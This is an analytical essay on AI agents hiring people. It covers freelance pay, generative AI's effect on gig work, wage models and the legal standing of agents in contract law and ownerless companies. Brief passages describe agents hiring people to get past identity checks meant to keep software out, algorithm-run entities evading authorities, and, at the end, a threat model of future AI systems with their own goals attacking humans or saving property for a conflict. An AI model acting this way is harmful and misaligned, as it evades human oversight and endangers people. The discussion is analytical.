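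Workers also make mistakes when they report their own pay. Adamo and Cantarella (2026), in *Work that Counts, and Work that Doesn't*, studied 1,632 people in Great Britain who take part in paid research on Prolific. They compared what workers remembered about a week with Prolific's records, and ran an experiment that randomly varied the pay for finding emojis in a grid. People responded strongly to unexpected changes in pay in the experiment, where the pay rate stayed on the screen. They responded much less in their ordinary work, unless they kept accurate track of their earnings. An AI agent that raised its rates without announcing it might therefore get few extra hours of work.

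It would also have to pay more than these medians to keep reliable people. *In Crowd Veritas* (2025) reports that, for studies that run over several sessions, workers consider about $13 an hour acceptable on Mechanical Turk, $10.50 on Prolific and $8.50 on Toloka. RentAHuman's median offer of $25 would exceed all three rates for a one-hour errand, but would fall below them if the worker also spent two hours travelling.

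### What generative AI did to freelance demand

Before ChatGPT, demand for freelancers was growing. Clients posted about 90 percent more projects on the large platforms in early 2021 than in mid-2016, according to Stephany and colleagues. In a 2022 World Bank survey, 60 percent of firms that hired online said they needed a skill they didn't have in-house. With ChatGPT, released that November, such firms could get many of those skills cheaply, if imperfectly.

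*The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment* (Hui, Reshef and Zhou, 2024) was an early attempt to measure AI's effect on freelancers. It compared freelancers on Upwork, one of the largest platforms, in occupations heavily exposed to AI, such as copy-editing, with those in less exposed ones. After ChatGPT's release, the exposed freelancers got 2 percent fewer jobs a month and earned 5.2 percent less, relative to the less exposed group. Image generators had a similar effect on designers. A good reputation gave no protection, and top freelancers seem to have lost more than others.

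Demirci, Hannane and Zhu (2025) found much larger effects in *Who Is AI Replacing?*, which uses more than a million job posts from a leading platform. Within eight months of ChatGPT's release, posts for work that AI could easily automate had fallen 21 percent relative to posts for work that depends more on manual skills. The fall was about 30 percent for writing and 21 percent for software and web development.

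The two results are compatible. Demirci and colleagues counted clients' job posts, while Hui and colleagues followed individual freelancers. If some freelancers give up, those who stay can share the remaining jobs. Both studies measured changes relative to a comparison group. If writing posts fall from 100 to 80 while posts in the comparison group rise from 100 to 101, the relative fall is about 21 percent, and part of it comes from growth in the comparison group.

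In *Winners and Losers of Generative AI*, Teutloff, Einsiedler and colleagues (2025) sorted job posts into 116 groups of skills and used a language model to judge whether AI could replace, complement or barely affect each one. Demand for replaceable skills such as writing and translation fell 20 to 50 percent below its earlier trend, most sharply for jobs lasting one to three weeks. Demand for machine-learning programming grew 24 percent, and demand for building AI chatbots nearly tripled.

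A translator can't easily take up the new work. Even where AI complements a skill, Teutloff and colleagues found that demand for beginners generally fell. Newcomers also get their first reviews from short, simple jobs, so losing those jobs makes it harder to start.

The platforms' own results show the same pattern. In the third quarter of 2025, Upwork's clients were spending at a rate of over $300 million a year on AI-related work, 53 percent more than a year earlier. That is less than a tenth of the roughly $4 billion a year that goes through the platform. Fiverr, a rival known for small jobs, had about 12 percent fewer active buyers than a year before, but the average buyer spent about 12 percent more. People with $20 writing jobs may have switched to chatbots while those with larger projects stayed, though a weak economy or higher prices could produce similar numbers.

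### People who train and judge AI

AI companies have also created a large market by paying people to produce the examples and judgements that models learn from. A worker might draw a box around every pedestrian in a street photo, so that a car's software learns to recognise people. For a chatbot, workers read two answers to the same question and choose the better one. The developer uses many thousands of these choices to train the model to give answers people prefer.

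Most data workers are contractors for outsourcing firms or find tasks on crowdwork platforms, according to ICCR's *The Exploitation of Data Workers*. Time magazine found that one such firm, Sama, paid Kenyan workers as little as $1.32 an hour to review descriptions of murder, rape and child abuse so that ChatGPT could learn to filter them out, according to Stanford Social Innovation Review.

As models improved, developers needed fewer simple labels from people. Models can now label ordinary photos and compare everyday answers, and developers have found that a small set of excellent examples can be more useful than a huge set of mediocre ones. So a company might now pay a tax lawyer to write a difficult question and a checklist for marking the answer. Developers train the model on the question, using software to score each attempt against the checklist. In September 2025, Business Insider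 reported that Elon Musk's company xAI had laid off about 500 general data annotators while planning to expand its team of specialists tenfold.

Experts earn far more than the people they replaced. Mercor, a company that recruits them for AI developers, was paying its contractors an average of more than $85 an hour in October 2025, according to TechCrunch. It had more than 30,000 contractors and paid out over $1.5 million a day. That comes to about $50 a day each, or 35 minutes of work at the average rate, so presumably many of them work only now and then rather than full time.

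This is the largest existing case of people doing tasks for AI. Mercor's daily payments alone were nearly thirty times the highest estimate of what programs pay one another through x402. As with Uber's photo checks, software often assigns the tasks and checks the results, but managers at AI companies decide which data to buy, approve the budgets and sign the contracts. A model that detected its own poor answers on tax law and ordered 500 questions from tax lawyers would be an economic actor in a way that today's models in training are not.

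The move to expert work also shows that a type of task may provide work for only a short time. Once workers have supplied enough examples of a skill, the developer needs fewer people who have only that skill.

### Remote projects that agents can finish

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) is the most direct test of how much freelance work agents can take over. It uses 240 projects that freelancers had already completed for pay, including product animations, floor plans, audio editing and small video games. The median project had taken 11.5 hours and cost $200. Each agent got the same brief and files as the freelancer, and human evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least equal to the freelancer's.

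In October 2025, an agent called Manus succeeded on 2.5 percent of these 240 projects, or 6 of them. The early failures were mostly obvious, with missing parts, corrupted files or amateurish work. In November 2026, Anthropic reported success rates of 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2, or about 99 projects, and about 21 percent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

Suppose a client has ten such projects at $200 each and tries an agent on all of them first. About four of the results are good enough, so the client pays freelancers $1,200 instead of $2,000. Someone still has to check all ten results, because the agent's failures aren't marked. Checking a logo takes a minute, but checking an architectural drawing may require an architect.

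The test leaves out work that requires talking with the client or working in a team, which is presumably harder to automate. Its 41.3 percent is a share of projects, not of money, so it would overstate the effect on freelancers' income if agents succeed mostly on low-paid projects. Even so, the figure has risen so fast that it would be unwise to assume any particular kind of remote project will stay with people for long. The work safest from automation is work that requires a physical presence, a legal identity or someone the client trusts.

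Agents could also compete with freelancers on the platforms, and they can take many jobs at once. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar, 2026) simulated a freelance market in which AI agents bid for work and built up reputations. When all jobs needed the same skill, the agents with the best reputations took most of the work. With 64 kinds of job, the work was spread much more evenly. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has an equal share and close to 1 when one agent has everything, fell from 0.70 to 0.24.

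Prices also fell when agents could see the previous round's winning bids, because the agents undercut one another. The most successful model won with bids averaging 55 percent of the client's budget. The simulation had no human workers, but a person who needs $10 an hour to live on couldn't match those falling prices for long.

### Workers who pass tasks to AI

Some people who take online tasks use a chatbot to do them. Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, paid 44 Mechanical Turk workers to shorten summaries of medical research. They recorded keystrokes to see who had pasted text, and trained a classifier to tell human summaries from ChatGPT's. They estimated that 33 to 46 percent of the workers had used a language model.

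The experiment was small and its task suited a chatbot perfectly, but a follow-up on Prolific found a similar rate of about 30 percent. Asking people not to use AI and making it harder to copy and paste roughly halved that rate. Workers have good reason to use AI, since someone paid $1 per summary earns five times as much per hour if each one takes two minutes instead of ten.

Workers who use chatbots can defeat an agent's purpose in hiring them. If a phone-case shop's agent pays twenty people to say which of two product descriptions they prefer, and eight of them ask a chatbot, the agent has paid for eight opinions it could have produced itself, and it may be unable to tell which eight. AI developers have the same problem on a larger scale when they pay for human judgements, because a model trained on those judgements may learn from another model's preferences.

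## When an agent would need to hire people

An agent can now do much of the remote work it might once have paid people for, so it needs a way to decide when a person is still worth the money. A simple rule covers most cases. The agent should hire someone if the task's value (V), multiplied by the chance of success (p), exceeds the wage (w) plus the cost of specifying and checking the work (c), and if no software or robot would do the job more cheaply:

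p × V > w + c

Suppose good photos of the damaged phone cases would add $40 to the shop's insurance payout. The visit costs $20 in wages, and writing the instructions and checking the photos costs another $5. The agent spends $25 for a chance at $40, so hiring is worthwhile only if the worker's chance of success is above 62.5 percent. With a worker who succeeds 90 percent of the time, the agent can expect to gain $11. If a botched visit cost the shop another $10, the threshold would rise to 70 percent.

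Escrow lowers the success rate the agent needs only if workers don't know how often they will go unpaid. With escrow, the agent pays the $20 only for photos it accepts, so if people still work for $20, a success rate of 25 percent would cover the $5. But workers who expect to go unpaid three times out of four would want $80 a task, and once workers allow for the risk, the threshold is back at 62.5 percent.

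Software can be the better choice even when it fails more often. Suppose the $40 task is a product drawing, and a program that costs $1 gets it right half the time. After $5 for checking, the program has an expected gain of $14, compared with $11 for the person. The agent does best by trying the program first and hiring the person only if the check finds a failure, for an average gain of $19.50. People would then get half the jobs, and fewer as the software improved. Software has already improved on the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index.

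Checking already costs five times as much as the software in this example. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) argues that the gap will widen everywhere, because computing keeps making work cheaper to automate while human time limits how cheaply anyone can verify it. That would create demand for people as checkers, but the paper also predicts that companies will skip checks when someone else bears the damage. An agent that never checks its drawings saves $5 a job and leaves its customers to find the mistakes. The number of checkers agents hire will therefore depend heavily on who pays for errors.

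### What people can still supply

The worker at the warehouse provides a physical presence there. Robots are the obvious competition for such work, and they are improving quickly. In September 2026 Figure, a Californian robot maker, reported that its humanoid robots completed 56 percent of trials that involved making beds, folding towels or tidying living rooms in 30 unfamiliar homes. A model trained without Figure's data on human behaviour completed 9 percent, according to Salvador (2026), in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*.

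A robot with a 56 percent chance of completing the $40 task would be worth using if it cost less than $17.40 per attempt. Sending one across Sacramento for a single visit would probably cost more, but a robot already working in the warehouse could do the job for very little. People will presumably lose this cost advantage one building at a time, and keep it longest in places where robots aren't used for anything else.

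Few buildings have such a robot so far. *What is a humanoid robot?* (Modern Robotics, 2026) cites an estimate that makers shipped 16,500 humanoids worldwide in the third quarter of 2026, up 347 percent on a year earlier. *Humanoid robots are starting real jobs* (Sellers, 2026) reports that most of the machines are still in labs and showrooms. If shipments kept growing at that rate, which is unlikely, they would pass a million a quarter within three years. Agents will therefore probably still need to hire people for physical presence for the next year or two, but it would be rash to predict much beyond that. Workers who record household chores for RentAHuman are helping to shorten that period, since Figure's results suggest that such data can be very valuable.

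People's advantage over agents in legal standing and verified identity comes from rules rather than skill. If a bank requires a named person, a better model doesn't help the agent, but a change in the rules could suddenly end that advantage. Some of the demand for these hires is also illegitimate, because an agent that hires someone to pass an identity check may be evading a rule meant to keep software out.

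Economists disagree about how long taste and the human touch will keep their value. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, find it hard to imagine computing power replacing athletes, because human struggle is part of what spectators pay for. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, expects that enough computing power will make up for the lack of a human touch in most cases. He asks whether anyone would insist on a human therapist if an AI matched the best in the world, knew them perfectly and was always available. Both arguments are thought experiments, and both could be right about different services. Running a phone-case shop takes a more ordinary kind of taste, a sense of what strangers will buy. Agents have been poor at this, but they will learn some of it from sales data without hiring anyone.

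The need for someone to hold responsible may last the longest of the five, but gig workers are badly placed to profit from it. Catalini and colleagues expect high rewards for those who insure the results of AI work. Most of that income would go to companies with capital, because a person earning $20 can't cover a $10,000 loss. Experts who can judge difficult work may do better, particularly if they become rare. Catalini and colleagues point out that people learn to judge work by first doing its simpler parts, which software is taking over.

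### Comparative advantage

Even an agent that is better than people at everything could gain from hiring them. The economist David Ricardo explained why with the principle of comparative advantage, which compares what each side gives up to make something. Suppose an agent and a person can each spend an hour making one of two products, A or B:

| | A per hour | B per hour | What one B costs |
|---|---|---|---|
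| Agent | 100 | 50 | 2 A |
| Person | 1 | 2 | 0.5 A |

The person gives up less A for each B than the agent does, so she should specialise in B and buy A from the agent. Any price between 0.5 A and 2 A per B leaves both better off. She makes two B an hour, so she earns between 1 A and 4 A an hour. Below that range she would do better making A herself, and above it the agent would do better making B itself.

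She therefore has something to sell even though the agent is 100 times better at A and 25 times better at B. But it doesn't follow that she can live on what she earns. If A sells for $1, she earns $1 to $4 an hour. If many new agents push the price of A down to 10 cents while her rent stays the same, she earns 10 to 40 cents an hour. In either case, she earns at most 4 percent of what the agent makes in the same hour.

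The effort of hiring can also prevent the deal. The agent would have to give up 4 A to make the two B she produces, and she won't work for less than 1 A, so the agent gains at most 3 A by hiring her. It can make 3 A in under two minutes. If explaining the job and checking the result takes longer than that, the agent should do the work itself. Comparative advantage ensures trade only when hiring takes almost no effort, and hiring through a marketplace takes much more because there are messages to answer, disputes to settle and photos to inspect.

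### When human tasks become bottlenecks

The outlook for wages is much better if agents' work is useless without something only people can do. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, model tasks as "weak links", where the scarcest task limits total output. A simple version with two tasks is

output = 1 / (1/a + 1/b)

Here *a* is the amount of work agents do and *b* the amount people do. If *b* stays at 10, output can never exceed 10, however much agents produce. The table assumes that markets pay for each task according to what one more unit of it would add:

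| Agents' work | People's work | Output | People's earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 5.0 | 2.5 |
| 20 | 10 | 6.7 | 4.4 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 9.9 | 9.8 |

People's earnings nearly quadruple although they do no more work, and their share of income rises from half to 99 percent.

Something similar can happen within one job. Gans and Goldfarb, in *O-Ring Automation*, study work in which the quality of each step multiplies the quality of the others. A worker who does three steps at 80 percent quality produces something 51 percent as good as it could be. If software does one step at 90 percent, and the time saved lets the worker reach 90 percent on the other two, that figure rises to 73 percent. The worker's remaining steps are worth more, so her income can rise. But Growiec (2021), in *Automation, Partial and Full*, finds that demand for human work rises only while some steps of a task still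 need people, and falls once software can do all of them.

Jones and Tonetti's simulations of the American economy depend on the same distinction. Almost all income eventually goes to labour if machines can never do 3 percent of tasks, and all of it goes to the owners of capital if machines can do everything. If automation continues at its historical pace, growth in the two cases is indistinguishable for about 75 years, and average income in 2060 is only 13 percent above its old trend. If all machines improve as fast as computers have, income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. The numbers are preliminary, and Jones and Tonetti estimated past automation by asking ChatGPT which tasks machines had taken over and when.

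A task that an agent needs a person to do pays well only if few people are available to do it. Every damaged delivery may need an inspection, for example, but almost anyone can photograph a box. RentAHuman has many more workers than tasks, so an agent there has no reason to raise its offer. Freelancers who lose remote work may well add to the supply of workers in the next few years.

### Wages tied to the cost of computing

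Restrepo's model of growth under artificial general intelligence (AGI) reaches a bleaker conclusion about labour's share. He defines AGI as the know-how to do any valuable work with a finite amount of computing, including physical work by machines that computers control. The amount of any kind of work that gets done is then

work = human labour + computing / α

where α is the computing needed to replace one unit of human labour. Restrepo also assumes that total computing grows without limit.

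Restrepo divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work, such as producing energy or food, has to expand if the economy is to keep growing. Supplementary work, such as hospitality or crafts, is valuable, but the economy can grow without more of it. He shows that computing eventually does all the bottleneck work, either alone or alongside people.

If agents made only A and left B to people, as Ricardo's principle might suggest, the supply of A would grow every year while people went on making the same amount of B. If B is a bottleneck, growth would stall, so agents would have to make B as well. Each B costs them 2 A to make, so nobody will pay a person more than 2 A for one. The person in the earlier example would earn 4 A an hour, however rich the economy became.

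When people and agents do the same job, a worker generally earns what the computing to replace her would cost. If that computing costs $12 an hour, she earns $12 an hour. Supplementary work that only people do pays less, because agents would take it over if it paid more. Restrepo thinks much of today's work could survive on these terms because the computing is worth more elsewhere.

In this model, labour's share of income falls to zero, but wages don't, because computing has other valuable uses. Labour's share can be no larger than people's share of all the computing in the economy, counting each person as the amount of computing needed to replace them. Once machines provide 99 times as much computing as people, labour gets at most 1 percent of income.

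Restrepo nevertheless argues that total wages would be at least as high as before AGI. If they were lower, a group of workers could move to a zone without AGI, produce as people used to, and earn their old wages. In a competitive economy nobody could gain by moving, so wages outside the zone must be at least that high. The argument holds only if labour and computing are the only scarce inputs. Workers in the zone would also need land and energy, and would have to outbid the AGI economy for them, as Restrepo acknowledges.

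Thompson and colleagues doubt the reassurance for other reasons. The comparison behind it is between a fully automated economy and one with no automation, but today's workers already live with some automation and could lose from more. The owners of AI could also gain enough political power to pay workers less than they contribute. And total wages can rise while particular workers lose badly. In Restrepo's own model, if the pace of automation depends on new algorithms, pay for a skill drops suddenly when software becomes able to do the last task that required it.

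### What divides the two positions

The bottleneck argument and Restrepo's model use similar mathematics, and Jones and Tonetti's full-automation case also ends with labour's share of income at zero. The argument and the model differ mainly over whether machines will never be able to do some essential work, however much computing they have. Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, changes only that assumption. Moravec's paradox is the observation that computers find perception and movement harder than reasoning. If machines can never do some essential physical tasks, labour keeps a fixed share of income in Bara's version, even with unlimited computing. If those tasks can be automated but need a very large amount of computing, labour's share lasts until that much is available.

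Bara's numerical example puts that date 92 years away, but it seems to treat an estimate of the world's AI computing per second as a yearly total. Correcting this would shorten the wait to about six years. The example covers only half a million workers, though, so a whole economy would take much longer. It is useful for showing how the argument works, but almost useless for predicting the date.

The cost of automating a task matters as well as whether it can be done. In a 2024 analysis cited by Thompson and colleagues, Svanberg and others looked at tasks that computer vision could already do in principle. They estimated that hiring people would still make sense for decades, even if the cost of automation halved every year. That estimate may prove too cautious, but it suggests that Restrepo could be right about the end state and that it could still take a long time to arrive. In the meantime,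 workers with scarce skills could earn a good deal by doing the work that holds up everything else, while other workers competed for errands.

### Hiring other agents

The same hiring rule applies when the worker is software. Hadfield and Koh note that agents can exchange information almost instantly and that developers can, in principle, design them not to shirk. Both would reduce the cost of specifying and checking work, so an agent may prefer to hire another agent over a person who charges the same price.

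The price is also likely to be lower. AI-Work, the simulated freelance market built by Chiu and colleagues, shows how a client's choice can favour cheap agents. Every round, each agent either bids for jobs or skips bidding to train a skill. The platform scores the bids, adds some random variation, and assigns the work. In the main experiments the score was proportional to

reputation^0.6 × (bid / budget)^−0.4

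Under the formula, a human bidder could lose to an agent with a lower reputation and a lower bid. On a job with a $20 budget, a person with a reputation of 0.9 out of 1 who bids $18 would score 0.98. An agent with a reputation of 0.8 who bids $11 would score 1.11 and usually win. Late in the simulation, winning bids averaged 61 percent of the budget when earlier winning prices were public, compared with 71 percent when they were secret. Agents also trained less when prices were public.

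Agents can also cope with bad times more easily than a freelancer with rent to pay, who can't always use a slump to train. During simulated recessions, when budgets fell to $1, agents prompted to plan strategically spent 25.3 percent of rounds training, up from 8.9 percent in normal conditions.

Chiu and colleagues left computing costs, disputes and explicit checks on the work out of their simulation. Real agents have to cover their model fees, which limits how low they can bid. The simulation is therefore better evidence that agents would undercut each other than of how low prices would go.

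A client still has one good reason to pay a person, at least to check an agent's work. Catalini and colleagues warn that AI systems checking each other can share blind spots, as Claudius and its manager did in Anthropic's shop. Suppose an agent makes mistakes in 10 percent of its drawings. A checker that catches nine in ten of those mistakes leaves 1 percent of the drawings wrong, while a checker built on the same model as the agent that catches only half leaves 5 percent wrong and may give the client false confidence. Using a different company's model might fix much of the problem for less than a person's wage.

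### Routine and irregular tasks

Agents would probably hire people more for unusual tasks than for routine ones, because the cost of setting up a machine is spread over every task it does. If setting up a machine to inspect boxes costs $5,000, that adds 50 cents per inspection for 10,000 identical inspections but $500 per inspection for ten. People are therefore more likely to keep work such as an occasional visit to an unfamiliar warehouse where the boxes are on the wrong shelf.

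Catalini and colleagues think the distinction between routine and non-routine work is becoming less useful than the one between measurable and unmeasurable work. Every bug is different, but a test shows at once whether a fix worked, so software can learn to fix bugs by trial and error. Visiting a lonely customer every Tuesday is routine, yet no simple score shows whether the visit went well. General-purpose robots also make irregular work easier to automate because they need less preparation for each new place, which is why Figure tested its robots in unfamiliar homes.

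Irregular tasks are also harder to delegate, because an agent can write instructions once for a thousand identical errands but has to think through each unusual one separately. If specifying and checking the warehouse visit cost $15 instead of $5, the worker would have to succeed more than 87.5 percent of the time, and the agent might reasonably decide to do without the photos.

The remaining work would also be hard to live on. If a warehouse visit pays $25 and takes an hour on site plus an hour of travel, the worker earns $12.50 an hour. But a worker who gets three visits a week earns only $75 a week.

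## Whether an agent can own property, make contracts or be liable

Agents already order stock and hire people, but no legal system gives them legal personality, the status that lets an entity own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. People and companies have this status but software doesn't, so when the phone-case shop's agent orders 200 cases, the law treats the order as the owner's. This rule is much older than AI agents, and it works well as long as someone can find the owner.

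### Contracts that nobody has read

In most of the United States, a supplier can have a contract with a buyer even if no person on the buyer's side saw the order. Under section 14 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model statute from 1999, two programs can form a contract between the parties using them "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what the programs did, according to the West Virginia Legislature's *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act*. The act applies in the District of Columbia and every state except New York, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*.

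The Act treats a program as a tool. A contract normally requires an intention to be bound, and under the Act that intention comes from the person who programmed the tool or used it. The drafters were thinking of systems such as a carmaker's computer that reorders parts when stock runs low. They expected that programs might one day learn from experience and change their own instructions, and left the courts to decide how the Act would apply to such programs.

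The Act gives more protection to a person who makes a mistake than to a business whose software makes one. If a customer types 20 instead of 2 when ordering from a shop's agent, and the agent offers no chance to correct the order, the customer can cancel by promptly reporting the error and returning the goods unused. If the agent itself makes the mistake, the shop has no such right and must rely on its contract terms or the general law of mistake.

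In July 2024 the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting, which countries can copy into their own legislation. Under article 7, the parties can agree on who a system's actions are attributed to. If they haven't, an action is attributed to whoever used the system for that purpose, even if the outcome was unexpected. To identify that person, the guide that UNCITRAL (2025) published with the law suggests looking at who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. An action can be attributed to someone who didn't know what the system was doing.

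An optional article 8 softens this. The other side can't rely on an action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other side knew, or should have known, that the user didn't expect it. If a shop's agent lists $3 phone cases at 3 cents, a wholesaler who orders 10,000 presumably knows something is wrong. If it lists them at $2.50, the buyer has no reason to be suspicious, and the shop has to deliver.

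### A chatbot's promise

When Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot answered that customers who had already travelled could claim the reduction within 90 days of buying the ticket, but it linked to a page on the airline's website that ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt flew from Vancouver to Toronto and back for C$1,630, and Air Canada refused to refund the difference between that price and the reduced fare.

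In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, the airline argued that it wasn't liable for information provided by its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" because it amounted to treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity. It found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, of which C$650.88 was damages and the rest interest and fees.

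The tribunal in Moffatt v. Air Canada found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation, so the case doesn't establish that a chatbot can bind a company to a contract. Air Canada hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and Moffatt had reasonably relied on it. By that reasoning, a company that had tested its chatbot thoroughly might owe nothing for a rare false answer, whereas a contract would bind the company however careful it had been. Air Canada also claimed that its contract terms protected it, but never gave the tribunal a copy of them.

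### Trades at 250 times the market price

The leading case on contracts between programs arose from trades on April 19, 2017, when software belonging to the trading firm B2C2 sold 309 ether, a cryptocurrency, for 3,092 bitcoin on an exchange run by Quoine. At the market rate, the ether was worth about 12 bitcoin.

In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal traced 13 trades to Quoine's failure to make necessary changes to its own systems. Quoine's exchange software then bought ether at the best price on offer for two customers who had traded with borrowed ether. That price was 10 bitcoin per ether, a fallback that B2C2's director, Maxime Boonen, had programmed so that B2C2's software could keep running when the exchange listed too few orders. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

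Quoine argued that the two customers had traded by mistake. A court can undo a contract if one side knew that the other was making a fundamental mistake, but here the seller was a program, and the law does not treat a program as knowing anything. The majority therefore looked at what the programmer knew. According to Fountain Court's *Major judgment in cryptocurrency case handed down by Singapore Court of Appeal* (2020), the test is whether the programmer knew, or should have known, that only someone making a mistake would accept the offer.

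WongPartnership's *Singapore Court of Appeal Clarifies Application of Unilateral Mistake in Algorithmic Trading* adds that the relevant period runs from the programming until the trade. The doctrine therefore also covers a programmer who notices the problem later and leaves the software running to exploit it. Boonen had foreseen no such problem, so the trades stood and Quoine had broken its contract with B2C2. One judge, Jonathan Mance, dissented. *Algorithmic Contracts* reports that he would have set a trade aside if a reasonable person who knew the circumstances would have seen that something had gone fundamentally wrong.

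The majority's test is difficult to apply to AI agents. B2C2's software was deterministic (the same input always produced the same output), which the court considered significant. Boonen's knowledge was a fair guide to what his program would offer. But the developer of a language model has never heard of the phone-case shop, and the owner may have written only a paragraph of instructions, so neither knows what the agent will offer. Mance's test avoids this difficulty because it depends on what would have been obvious to an outsider, and article 8 of the Model Law takes a similar approach. Courts will probably find that approach easier to use for AI agents.

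### The courier who never got paid

Suppose the shop's owner tells the agent to send everything by post and to spend at most $20 on any delivery. A customer complains about a broken case, and the agent hires a courier for $90 to drive a replacement across Sacramento that evening. The courier delivers it, but the agent has only $12 left in its wallet and never pays.

If the agent is a tool, the owner owes $90. The owner used it to arrange deliveries, and under article 7 the owner is not excused by being surprised at what it did. Article 8 would help the owner only if the courier had reason to know about the limit, for instance because the agent had shown the courier a signed payment mandate capped at $20.

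The answer is less certain under the law that governs human agents. Hadfield and Koh point out that principals are generally liable only for what their agents do within actual or apparent authority. The $90 booking exceeded the agent's actual authority. Its apparent authority depends on what the owner led the courier to believe. If the shop had already paid for three similar trips, the courier could reasonably assume that this one was authorized too. The courier would have a much weaker case if this were the first booking from an unknown account.

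If a shop's human employee exceeded their authority by hiring a courier, the courier could usually sue the employee instead of the shop's owner. With software there is no employee to sue, which is a good reason for courts to keep treating agents as tools. Even if the contract doesn't bind the owner, a court might order the owner to pay a reasonable price for a delivery that benefited the shop.

For small jobs, escrow protects the courier better than contract law does. Knowing that the owner owes the money hardly helps the courier if nobody can find the owner. A court could order the marketplace or the payment company to reveal who opened the account, but the account may be in a false name. The JURIST commentary names the developer, the account holder and the marketplace as possible parties to a contract like the courier's, but the Model Law doesn't deal with claims against the company that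 provided the system. Few people would go to court over $90 anyway. Moffatt's tribunal fees alone came to C$125, though Air Canada had to refund them.

Registering every agent to an accountable person, one of the two routes Hadfield and Koh describe, would give the courier someone to sue. But that person would have to answer for everything the agent does, and Hadfield and Koh point out that the law seldom holds people liable for what they could neither foresee nor prevent. The vaguer an agent's instructions, the more of its actions are of this kind. Holding the owner liable for them seems fair for contracts, because the owner chose to use the agent and the courier didn't, but it is harder to justify for crimes.

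### Companies without people

All these rules assume that the agent has an owner. For an agent without one, the obvious way to get legal standing is to use a company. In *Rights, Persons, and Organizations* (1986), the legal theorist Meir Dan-Cohen imagined a company that gradually replaces its workers with machines, hands its decisions to computers and buys back its own shares until nobody owns it. According to JURIST's commentary, he argued that outsiders would hardly notice and that the company's legal status would barely change. The commentary concludes that the law should focus on who actually controls an arrangement, regardless of the paperwork.

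Corporations can't easily follow Dan-Cohen's path. Delaware, for example, requires a corporation's directors to be human. Limited liability companies (LLCs) have looser rules, and in 2014 the law professor Shawn Bayern described how someone could use them:

1. A person sets up an LLC as its only member, the LLC equivalent of a shareholder.
2. The company's operating agreement requires it to do whatever a particular program decides, and to continue if it has no members.
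3. The person transfers the shop's money and stock to the company.
4. The person resigns.

The program still has no legal personality, but it controls a company that does. The company can own the stock, sign contracts and be sued.

Many states base their LLC laws on a model statute that dissolves a company after 90 days without members. Bayern reads this as a default that the operating agreement can override. Critics such as Matthew Scherer reply that legislatures never meant to allow companies without members and that courts wouldn't read the statute so literally. Bayern also suggested a workaround in which two companies own each other, so that each has a member but no person owns either. A judge could easily see through that. Banks are a practical obstacle too, because they ordinarily want the name of a person who controls the company.

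In *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), the legal scholar Lynn LoPucki argued that such tricks are hardly necessary, because anyone can form a company and let an algorithm run it. LoPucki warned that such an entity would be particularly useful to criminals, since it can't go to prison and could move its assets or re-form in another state when the authorities pursued it. States compete for the fees companies pay to register, so none has much reason to be strict. The weakness in this version is that the human owners can usually dismiss the algorithm. Andon Market, the shop that Luna manages, works much like this.

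A trust can similarly give an agent a good deal of control over property, but not ownership. A person or company could hold the shop's money as trustee and promise to follow the agent's directions, but the trustee would be the legal owner and responsible for the money. An ordinary private trust also needs a beneficiary who can take the trustee to court, and software can't do that. Some states allow trusts for a purpose instead of a beneficiary, but a person still has to enforce them.

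A cryptocurrency wallet needs no trustee or registration. Whoever has the secret key can spend the money, and a program can have the key. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, mentions research on agents that run with their own wallets. Of the four methods, this is the only one that clearly works already, but only in that the agent can pay. The agent can't sue a thief who empties the wallet. A court may also have no way to seize the money if the agent cheats a supplier, so a careful supplier would insist on payment in advance.

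Courts also tend to look for people behind unregistered organisations. In 2023 an American federal court ordered Ooki DAO, a trading organisation run by votes of its token holders, to pay about $644,000. Ooki DAO had never registered as a company, and nobody appeared to defend it. The regulator treated it as an association of the people who voted. Since 2021 Wyoming has let such organisations register as LLCs and describe themselves as managed by an algorithm, but they still have members.

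No court is known to have upheld the legal status of a company that software controls and nobody owns. Someone may have quietly set one up, and it could trade for years without a challenge. Its status would become clear only if a creditor, a tax office or a former member took it to court.

### The case for limited rights

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein argue that AI systems themselves should have the rights to make contracts, hold property and sue over harm, as companies already do. They think these rights would make humans safer. Their argument applies to future systems that can pursue their own long-term goals, some of which people won't share.

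They describe people and such systems as caught in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side has reason to attack although both would be better off in peace. The numbers here are made up, and show what one side gets from each choice:

| | Other side stays peaceful | Other side attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Stay peaceful | 2 | 0 |
| Attack | 3 | 1 |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and get 1 each, when peace would have given them 2 each. If peaceful trade gives each side another 2, peace yields 4, while attacking a peaceful trading partner yields only 3. Salib and Goldstein argue that many small, enforceable deals could change the incentives in this way. A right not to be needlessly harmed would have little effect, because it would give neither side much to gain from the other.

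The argument depends on how much trade is worth. If trade adds only 0.5, peace yields 2.5 and attacking still yields more. People would therefore need something valuable to sell to very capable systems, which is doubtful if explaining a job to a person takes a system longer than doing it itself. Even when trade is worth 2, a side that expects an attack does better by attacking. A system that can own property can also save up for a conflict it expects to win.

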